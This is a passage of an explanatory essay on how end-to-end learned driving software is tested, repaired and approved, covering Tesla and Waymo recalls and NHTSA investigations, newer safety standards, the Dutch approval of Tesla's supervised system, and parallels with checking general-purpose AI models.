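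The explanation also has to be tested on enough scenes. By the same formula as for test miles, 3,000 scenes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the explanation fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenes of that kind. Engineers would have to include rare scenes and repeat the tests after each retraining. But computers can run thousands of these tests far faster than a fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles, so this is a realistic requirement for developers.

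The result would still be a statistical estimate. A stricter proof is possible only if the software computes the path from the explanation alone. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) moves toward this by deriving the written reasoning from the state of the planning program that produced the path. The text then describes the actual calculation, but a network trained to imitate both the text and the path would need to be tested again.

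If the path depends only on the explanation, engineers can feed in artificial explanations and check the path each one produces, as they did with object lists in the modular pipeline. But the explanation is then an interface between two modules, and the planner cannot use anything the explanation leaves out, such as how a chicken is moving its legs.

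## Whether a fault can be traced and repaired

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their software was designed to roll through some stop signs. In the United States, a recall is a maker's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, with a remedy that can be a software update. Tesla switched the feature off. An end-to-end network can learn the same habit from human drivers, but engineers would then have no separate feature to switch off.

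### The rolling stop under two designs

Tesla introduced the rolling stop in October 2020. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would cross a junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping only if seven conditions held: the owner had turned the function on, every road into the junction had a stop sign, the car was already below 5.6 mph, the software had detected no relevant moving cars, it had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and no road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

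Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall the next day. It expected to start sending out the update in early February. Engineers could trace the behaviour to one function, and without that function the car did what it had done for the previous 15 months whenever one of the function's required conditions was not met.

This example makes faults in hand-written software look easier to trace and repair than they often are, because the rolling stop was deliberate. If the car had missed a stop sign half hidden by a tree, the engineers would have found it much harder to trace the cause, even in the older design.

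Version 12 of Tesla's driving software probably learned to roll through stop signs from recordings of human drivers, since by Tesla's count only 0.5% of drivers stop fully. Mobileye calls this the "AV alignment" problem. The car that Kothari described still rolled over a stop line despite special training.

Other bad habits are harder to attribute to imitation. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three videos (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026). If so, the network may have copied people who speed past schools, or it may have missed the signs. These faults need different repairs, but no one can tell them apart from a video taken outside the car.

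### How developers change a learned habit

Developers can change the recordings, the reward or the rules around the network. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a developer has a million recordings of drivers approaching stop signs, and 0.5% of them end in a full stop. Keeping only those leaves 5,000 recordings and discards everything the network could learn about junctions from the other 995,000. The developer could instead keep them all and give the full stops more weight. For the two groups to count equally, each full stop needs 199 times the weight of a rolling stop. That weighting also magnifies anything peculiar about those 5,000 drives. Many of those drivers probably stopped because someone was crossing, so the network might learn to stop for people and cars but still roll through an empty junction.

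With reinforcement learning, the developer can penalise a rolling stop. Suppose the car loses 3 points for the progress lost in a full stop, and 10 points for rolling through a sign that applies to its lane. Stopping then gives the better expected score whenever there is more than a 30% chance that the sign applies. If engineers raise the penalty to 100 to make the stops more reliable, that threshold falls to 3%. The car may then start braking for signs that face a side road, which the driver behind does not expect.

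A runtime checker can enforce a rule without changing the network, such as by rejecting any path that crosses the stop line before the car has stopped. In principle, the car then drives as before everywhere else. But the rule leaves the car stationary at an empty junction, a situation that is rare in the training recordings, so the network may be poor at setting off again.

Retraining has side effects because the same parameters produce many behaviours. Let *L*ₛ be the network's error at stop signs and *L*ₘ its error when merging. A small training step of size η that reduces *L*ₛ changes the parameters by −η∇*L*ₛ, and the merging error changes by approximately

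Δ*L*ₘ ≈ −η ∇*L*ₘ · ∇*L*ₛ

Merging also improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, but gets worse if they point in opposing ones. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing merging examples into the new training data, but this protects only the behaviours they include. Elluswamy's hope that one large network can avoid the "whack-a-mole problem" depends on the network having enough capacity to reduce all these errors together.

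In a pipeline with separately trained modules, retraining the detector leaves the planner's parameters unchanged, but the planner's behaviour can change because it receives different object lists.

All these repairs require the developer to know what to repair. Muñoz, the AI Sweden engineer, told Yoshida that it is difficult to work out which parts of the training data make an end-to-end model malfunction. The likely cause is obvious when a network mishandles stop signs, but much less obvious when it runs a red light, which few human drivers do deliberately.

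### The red-light investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving on 7 October 2025. It initially covered an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning into oncoming lanes, or going straight from a turn-only lane. Some drivers said they had little warning or time to intervene.

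In at least some of the red-light cases, the car apparently stopped and then drove on. The network might have stopped detecting the light, responded to a green light for another lane, or followed a neighbouring car that moved off. In a modular pipeline, the log would show which colour the perception module had passed to the planning module. Tesla's network can also output the colour of traffic lights, but a correct "red" in that output would not show that the car's driving depended on it.

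Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the problem might be repeatable. If so, engineers can test a repair on the same scene. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there, but did not describe the action. A change to the map at Joppa would not help at other junctions, while retraining might help elsewhere or cause new errors.

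By 3 December the number of reports had risen to 80, and NHTSA sent Tesla eleven requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, the agency wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what movement the system planned. Tesla also had to describe the "failure mechanism(s)" and every related software change, with evidence of its effect on safety. The deadline was 19 January 2026, and Tesla could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer.

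The questions about perception and planning fit a modular pipeline better than a single network. The request to describe changes and their effects suits either design, and may produce better evidence, because the answers can show whether a repair worked without anyone having to explain the network.

The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, listed it as one of three concurrent federal inquiries into Full Self-Driving. Another of the three concerns crashes in poor visibility, and NHTSA upgraded it that month to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had developed an update for the problem, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. This is some evidence that such faults are hard to repair, but it does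 not show whether the difficulty lies in the network, the cameras or Tesla's choice of fix.

People outside the company often can't even tell which software was driving. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data shows driver assistance was engaged when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old in Buena Vista, New Jersey. The data does not show whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, so the crash cannot yet be used as evidence of how learned networks handle stop signs.

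### Waymo's school buses

If structure makes faults easy to repair, Waymo should have an advantage, because its software has named modules, readable outputs and hand-written rules. When its cars began passing stopped school buses, its engineers found a specific cause in autumn 2025. US drivers must wait while a stopped school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. The cars had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

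The features were already in the software, but the fault appeared only when Waymo changed the predictions. Fixed interfaces are supposed to let engineers replace one module without verifying the whole system again. The new predictions may well have been better on average, but they still set off a bad response elsewhere in the system, which a test of prediction alone could have missed.

Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and by 17 November they had updated all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way for another vehicle over waiting for a school bus. The update was complete eight weeks after the first known incident, which is fairly quick and good evidence that engineers can trace some faults through a jointly trained system.

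But the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the update yet, but the one in December must have. The district complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. In one recording, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

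Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, then began investigating another Austin incident, from 12 January 2026. Either the update missed some versions of the original fault, or the cars also passed buses for another reason, so engineers who find one cause still have to show that it is the only one.

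### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones went worse. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last two come mainly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned works in Phoenix, in six incidents | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved awareness of closures |
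| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, updated the software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Corrective action, which did not satisfy California |
| 9 November | Three more | Stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars, with no fix yet |

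Waymo attributed the spring incidents to its cars failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure of perception and the second of planning, so even with named modules the same behaviour had at least two possible causes. The June update addressed both. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help.

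California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and there were no collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides that year.

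On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. It had already fixed that fault, but had repeatedly failed to fix how its cars handled closed lanes, even though the architecture was the same. The variety of the scenes may matter more than the architecture, since cones, signs and lane shifts differ at every site.

Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on how they handle closed lanes. It responded similarly earlier in the year after cars drove onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the interim remedy was to tighten weather restrictions and update the maps. Shrinking the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the cars may drive, can protect people whatever kind of software the cars use, because nobody has to find the cause of the fault first, but it doesn't repair the software.

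Waymo's record weakens the claim that structure makes repair easy, but it does not show that a single network would be easier to repair. A defender of the modular pipeline could also blame the joint training. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who could not inspect Waymo's software, told Yoshida in 2025 that she suspected end-to-end learning had caused the Waymo cars shown in videos to turn into oncoming traffic.

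Counting recalls would not settle the matter either, because Waymo owns its cars and has no driver to prevent a violation, while Tesla's supervising drivers correct many mistakes before they become incidents.

### How much of the old safety record carries over

After a repair, most of the developer's safety record comes from older versions. Koopman doubts that safety data carries over to an end-to-end redesign, and adds that a new design can seem better simply because nobody has used it long enough to find its faults.

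A routine update changes much less than a redesign, but small risks add up. If each release has a 1% chance of a serious new flaw that testing misses, the chance that at least one of twenty releases has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Engineers usually respond with regression testing, in which they rerun a stored set of tests after every change. Each crash or near miss on the road can become a test for later versions, so the old miles remain useful even though they don't measure the new software. The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so Tesla, Wayve and Waymo can all use it.

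Engineers have to compare the results scenario by scenario, because the total number of failures can fall even as new ones appear. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one fails 80. The new version might have fixed 70 old failures and introduced 50 new ones. If the new failures involve pedestrians and the old ones involved awkward parking, the new version is worse even though it fails less often.

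A stored test set contains only situations in which earlier versions failed or that engineers thought to add, and a redesigned network can fail in others. Waymo assesses each major change against its readiness criteria, so the release that caused the school-bus fault had presumably passed them.

Koopman is therefore right about the headline figures. Engineers can learn little about a system from the crash rate of a very different one until they have tested how the two differ. Other parts of the record are more useful for the new software. For example, the frequency of sudden cut-ins depends mostly on the road, so a developer can reuse it in simulations.

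### Repairs as a test of the designs

Companies could produce better evidence by publishing, for each repair, the software version, how often the fault occurred per mile before and after, and which other behaviours got worse. Confirming a repair can take months. If a fault used to occur about once a week across the fleet, three weeks of similar driving without it would show, with 95% confidence, that it had become rarer. Showing that it had become ten times rarer would take about 30 weeks without the fault. For faults that occur once a year, engineers would have to rely mostly on simulation.

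A controlled experiment could separate the effect of a system's design from the effect of the company that built it. Researchers would train a modular pipeline, a modular end-to-end system and a single network on the same recordings, and plant the same faults in the training data, for example by removing most of the examples of cars stopping fully at stop signs. Engineers who did not know what had changed would try to find and repair the faults. The researchers would count the correct diagnoses, the hours spent and the unrelated scenarios that each repair broke. If the engineers working on the single network did about as well as the others, Muñoz's view that tracing faults in such a network is "just short of impossible" would be hard to defend.

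## What standards and regulators now accept as proof

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's supervised driving system for public roads without publishing any account of how the network chooses its path. Standards newer than ISO 26262 give less weight to tests of separate parts and more to the developer's working methods, the data used to train the network and the performance of the finished car.

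### What the newer standards ask for

UL 4600 came first. The American safety organisation UL published it in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and Philip Koopman was its principal author. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle over its whole life. It also lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must deal with each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, such as how often the car passes a cyclist too closely, to measure after release whether the safety case's assumptions still hold.

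UL 4600, Koopman's own standard, sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no architecture. It therefore allows end-to-end learned networks, which he distrusts, if the developer can make a convincing safety case without evidence about individual parts.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending the V model of ISO 26262 with a safety lifecycle for AI. Developers identify hazards that come from the AI's behaviour, define the boundary of the AI component, check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitor the AI once it is in use. A developer can treat an entire driving network as one component, with sensor data as its input and a trajectory as its output. Much of the safety argument then has to depend on the data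 requirements.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers complete automated driving systems at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must take over when asked, and at Level 4. It builds on ISO 26262 and SOTIF and treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. After the sale, the developer must monitor the cars, analyse incidents, assess each change, rerun tests and update the safety case. Tesla's supervised system is Level 2, so the standard does not cover it.

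None of the three documents bars end-to-end designs, although Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki advised in 2017 that machine learning should stay inside components. They don't make such designs easy to get accepted, though. Chen and colleagues think a developer can hardly justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because validated standards are lacking. That claim comes from a 2019 paper that predates all three documents. It is still partly true, because the standards list what a developer's argument must cover but mostly don't specify how much evidence is enough.

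### AMLAS and the data as a specification

The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building such an argument around a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages, which run alongside development and each contribute evidence to the safety case. Borg and colleagues had already used AMLAS for their simulated pedestrian-braking system.

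The York researchers' worked example is a road-sign detector inside a conventional perception pipeline. The last column extends the stages to an end-to-end network.

| Stage | Road-sign detector | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Set out the detector's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to | The role is all of the driving, and the hazards are those of the whole car |
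| 2. Requirements | Turn "obey stop signs" into requirements on finding, placing and classifying signs | "Stop before the line" remains a requirement on driving |
| 3. Data | Specify which labelled images the team needs for training, validation and testing | Specify which drives it needs, and how well the people in them should be driving |
| 4. Learning | Show that the way the team trained the model suits the requirements | The same, including any reward used in reinforcement learning |
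| 5. Verification | Test the detector on images that were not in the training data | Test the network in closed-loop simulation |
| 6. Deployment | Check that the car still meets its safety requirements with the detector installed | Much the same test as stage 5, but in a real car |

The second stage, which translates hazards into requirements, matters most for the detector. A missed stop sign can send the car into a junction at speed. Recognising a sign correctly but locating it wrongly can be just as dangerous, for example if a car on a motorway brakes for a sign that applies only to the exit. Engineers can write a separate requirement for each kind of error and count how often it happens. An end-to-end network has no separate detector to write these requirements for, so stages 2 and 6 become nearly the same and the method loses much of its detail.

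Stage 3, which covers the data, carries over best to end-to-end networks. Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the component's specification, and the process allows a team to return to this stage later. If verification shows that the detector fails in low sun, the team may tighten the requirement in stage 2 and then collect more low-sun images. A team working on an end-to-end network can do that too.

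AMLAS is also limited in scope. It focuses on supervised learning completed before release, and Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional networks, not generative models such as large language models. A vision-language-action model refined by reinforcement learning, like Alpamayo, is very different from their example.

### The Warwick safety case for Wayve

A team at the University of Warwick, together with a safety engineer from Wayve, tried a broader scheme on Wayve's AV2.0.

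 Chen and colleagues begin with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replace it with the more tangible claim that it meets all its requirements. At this point the safety case for a pipeline would divide the car into parts. Theirs divides the developer's work instead:

- The first division is into setting requirements, testing, and looking after the cars once they are on the road.
- Each of these splits into stages, such as test planning or incident handling, which makes 15 stages in all.
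- Every stage needs evidence about its people, tools, methods, materials and organisational setting. "Materials" includes datasets and test results.

Each of those 75 items also needs a second claim, that someone has checked the quality of the evidence. This makes at least 150 small arguments. The team can attach "defeaters", or objections, to these arguments, and the developer must either answer each one or openly accept it as remaining risk.

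Stages of work therefore replace modules as the units of verification. In the example of the pedestrian at night, traceability would link the braking requirement to a dataset with enough night scenes, a score for that dataset's quality, a qualified tester, the test results, and a method for spotting failures after release. An auditor can check each of these, but only the test results describe what the network does when the pedestrian steps off the kerb.

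Chen and colleagues published three of the 15 worksheets for AV2.0, and these list 41 items of evidence. Seventeen are résumés of people such as the test manager. Fifteen are written descriptions of methods for monitoring and updating the cars, and an audit report is supposed to confirm each one. The other nine are requirements documents and records of changes to them. None is a driving result, although results would belong in a worksheet the paper does not include.

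Two steps in the argument remain unproved. The first is that a car is safe if it meets all the requirements. This is true only if the requirements are complete and correct, which is a side claim in the scheme. Proving that claim is the long-tail problem in another form. The second unproved step is that good work produces a good network. Competent people can follow sound procedures and still train a network with a hidden flaw. ISO 26262 also relies on the quality of the work, but it adds tests of the parts. Chen and colleagues consider their current qualitative checks insufficient for complex evidence and want to develop numerical measures of confidence.

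### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch approval shows what a regulator accepted in practice. In the European Union, a maker needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a vehicle or system. UN Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems in which the driver remains responsible, but Tesla's system does not fully comply with it. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the existing rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on highways, while Tesla's also works in cities.

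RDW therefore combined Regulation 171 with an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, that article lets a country approve technology that common rules don't yet cover. The approval at first applied only in the Netherlands, but other countries could recognise it individually, and an EU-wide vote could extend it to all 27 members. Ford's hands-free motorway system had already received an Article 39 approval.

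RDW examined FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that RDW did more than 3,000 hours of testing and over 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

That distance is about 1.1 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it injures people no more often than American drivers do. Driving 1.1 million miles without an injury would rule out only injury rates more than about three and a half times that of American drivers. The drivers were also there to prevent crashes. RDW's evidence could support a judgement that the system drives competently, but the distance was too short to establish a crash rate.

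RDW compared data from test vehicles that had the system with data from recent Teslas that met European safety rules but didn't have it. This is fairer than Tesla's US comparison with the national average, because the cars are of similar age and have similar equipment. RDW has not published what it measured, who drove the test vehicles or what the result was.

The choice of drivers could greatly affect the results of such comparisons. In April 2026, Tesla sent regulators across Europe its own study, which compared cars driven by its professional engineering drivers with Teslas driven by ordinary owners. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that the sample was too small to compare crash rates. Tesla used substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and infrequent use of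 the indicators. Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined the study for Reuters said it gave no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. RDW has not said whether its own comparison had the same weaknesses.

RDW assessed whether Tesla's data was complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts "independently reviewed" Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW's wording does not make clear whether the experts repeated the calculations from the raw data, which would be much stronger evidence, or only read through the method.

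### What the driver contributes

RDW based its claim that the system is safe on how it monitors the driver. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. The system warns inattentive drivers and, if they remain inattentive, stops them from using it for a while. In April RDW said that this strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June it claimed only that the system was "at least as safe" as the others.

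A network that nobody can fully inspect was able to pass because RDW approved it in combination with a driver, who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The driver in effect replaces the runtime checker. The approval is therefore weak evidence of how the network would drive alone, for the same reason that Tesla's supervised miles are.

It also makes the quality of the monitoring crucial. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks how much hands-off driving slows a driver's reactions, whether the system notices a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW assessed the risk that people come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. Short tests with alert drivers would not reveal this growing over-reliance.

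ETSC also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night, which matters for the pedestrian in dark clothes. RDW's June explanation lists traffic, road types and weather among its test conditions but does not mention darkness.

### Objections in parliament and from other countries

The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, had to defend the approval in parliament on 16 June, after Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators misleading safety statistics, including the claim that its system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026), one researcher counted only airbag crashes for both groups and got a factor of about three, though this comparison still favoured Tesla because its cars are newer.

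Karremans answered that these statistics were not the basis of the approval. De Hoop, a member of the lower house, then asked whether Karremans had read the figures and studies himself (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Karremans replied that the ministry had the assessment, but that it involved billions of data points and he had not gone through them all.

Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that RDW told Reuters it had not relied on data submitted by Tesla. Yet RDW's own explanation describes how it used and validated Tesla's data. The two statements most likely refer to different data. Norway's road authority, which has seen some of the Dutch material, says it differs from what Tesla publishes on its website. If so, RDW could truthfully deny relying on the American statistics and still have relied partly on European data that Tesla had collected.

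Early results after the approval are encouraging but hard to interpret. RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla reported three collisions over almost the same distance, all on smaller roads. RDW presumably did not count these as relevant, but it has not published its definition.

Outsiders cannot check the tests done by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which says that releasing the details would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Regulators in six other European countries gave Reuters similar answers. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, sees no reason why the details could not be public. A safety case is persuasive because people can look for gaps in its argument. Here only the authorities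 can do that, and other countries rely heavily on the Dutch assessment.

Emails obtained by Reuters raise doubts about how closely RDW examined Tesla's system. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months' work and argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to watch. RDW offered to observe some of the tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details". This may be the most worrying concession for a learned driver, because an update can change any behaviour that RDW tested. RDW says that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not affect its independence.

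Other regulators mostly objected to things the car visibly did. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that the system could exceed speed limits, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s FSD rollout in Europe runs into the regulator scepticism*. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system in its current form because of speeding and inadequate driver monitoring. Finland's agency had often seen it make safer decisions than a human driver, but worried about steep, winding roads and about whether drivers could take over after a sudden mistake. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that a Danish regulator wrote that the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour.

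### Changes before the EU vote

Tesla responded to the objections in autumn 2026. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the German transport ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading. It also cut the maximum by which drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must now hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* lists these changes, and RDW says it has assessed and approved changes to the system under its new name.

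All of these changes concern how the car behaves, what the driver must do or what the product is called. None required anyone to explain how the network works. Regulators can negotiate effectively over a speed limit because they can state it as a number and test it without examining the network. They would find it much harder to write a similar condition for recognising a pedestrian.

The changes persuaded Germany, and on 6 October its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed fast EU-wide approval. Sweden and France still had concerns, and the vote was delayed from October to December at the earliest, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). By early December, at least twelve EU countries, including Italy, had approved the system nationally.

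The responsible EU committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months. The result was still uncertain in early December because the European Commission was asking for technical changes to resolve safety concerns.

Whatever the vote decides, much of the proof is meant to come after the approval. RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year, and can impose measures if the data shows a problem. Monitoring in other countries is less clear. According to ETSC, a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would also analyse data from countries that adopt its approval, and RDW said it would contact those countries' authorities if something happened there. ETSC wants independent investigators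 to treat crashes involving such systems like aviation incidents, because a software fault is present in every car that runs the same software.

### The UN, British and American routes

Three other routes apply to cars that drive without supervision, which have no attentive human to make up for what the authorities don't know about the network.

| Route | Evidence before the car carries the public | Can an opaque network pass? |
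|---|---|---|
| EU approval of a supervised system | The authority's driving tests, the maker's fleet data and driver monitoring | Yes, as Tesla's did in the Netherlands |
| UN draft on automated driving | An audit of the maker's safety management, a safety case, and track and road tests | In principle, if the safety case convinces the authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A government assessment that the car can drive itself safely and legally | In principle, on evidence of how it drives |
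| US self-certification | The maker's declaration that the vehicle meets federal standards | Yes, because those standards do not test how well software drives |

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations was due to vote in June 2026 on a draft regulation for automated driving systems. The draft, whose approach EVXL calls outcome-based, does not prescribe an architecture. Makers must have a system for managing safety, which the authority audits, and must present a safety case that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The authority then tests some of the claims on tracks and roads, and the maker reports on how the cars perform after release. These requirements come close to turning the ideas of UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 into law. A developer without evidence about individual parts could still pass, but would have to tell the authority what evidence it relies on instead.

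Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised self-driving car behaves. The government must set safety principles that aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and it lets inspectors investigate incidents. These provisions could matter more for an opaque network than for a pipeline, because authorities assessing a network depend heavily on the developer's own test results.

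The UN draft also uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. This is sensible but hard to measure, because nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers. A developer has to argue from scenarios instead, for example by showing that its car brakes at least as early as a model of an attentive driver would. The developer can produce this evidence using only the network's inputs and outputs.

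In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. Tesla declared that the Cybercab, which has no manual controls or mirrors, meets every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an audit of that declaration on the day of the launch in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and requests the process and technical data behind the certification. The agency particularly wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to such a car.

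Federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. The audit could therefore find the certification valid without anyone having examined how the network drives, or find it invalid because of a missing mirror. The federal government can still act on dangerous driving through defect investigations and recalls, and some states, including California, require permits. But at the federal level, Tesla needed less evidence about its driving software to launch a driverless car than it needed in the Netherlands for a car whose driver must watch the road.

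## Whether driving foreshadows the checking of general-purpose AI models

People use general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents, for many tasks that nobody specified in advance. Developers have to argue that a large trained network is safe without being able to fully specify what it should do or fully understand how it works. Makers of end-to-end cars already face this problem on public roads and before regulators, so their experience may show how the checking of general-purpose models will develop.

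### Who draws the comparison

Missy Cummings, the George Mason professor, makes the comparison most directly. She flew Navy fighters and later advised NHTSA on safety. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she wrote that the AI in cars works on "the same principles as ChatGPT", because both guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering movement. She drew five lessons, and Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides, applies them to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker":

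- Automation moves human error from operating a machine to writing its software.
- The ways an AI can fail are hard to predict.
- Estimating probabilities is not the same as judging well under uncertainty.
- Maintaining an AI matters as much as creating it.
- An AI affects the larger system around it, as when stalled robotaxis block a street.

Cummings's example of poor maintenance is a March 2023 crash in which a robotaxi run by Cruise, GM's former subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise's model estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. A model can become wrong when the world changes, even if nobody touches the software. Cummings expects the same to happen to language models as their training data ages.

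In a September 2026 interview with Physics Today, she said performance is unpredictable because neural networks are "nondeterministic by design". A language model, for example, can answer the same question differently each time. She strongly opposes putting such models in control of weapons or nuclear reactors. Her explanation is only partly right. Language models vary mainly because developers make them choose each word partly at random, and developers can turn most of that randomness off. The harder problem is that a small change in the input can change the output greatly. Her 2023 article gave better examples of this. A car may drive the same road differently when the sun is at another angle, and a chatbot may answer differently when the user reorders the words.

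Other people use driving to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former AI director, treated self-driving as a case study for AGI in a 2024 essay. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that work on self-driving began in the 1980s and was still unfinished. He also said that each extra "nine" of reliability, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called autonomous driving a lower bound on AGI, and a very low one. That lower bound now looks doubtful, because language models learned to do professional programming while most cities still had no driverless cars.

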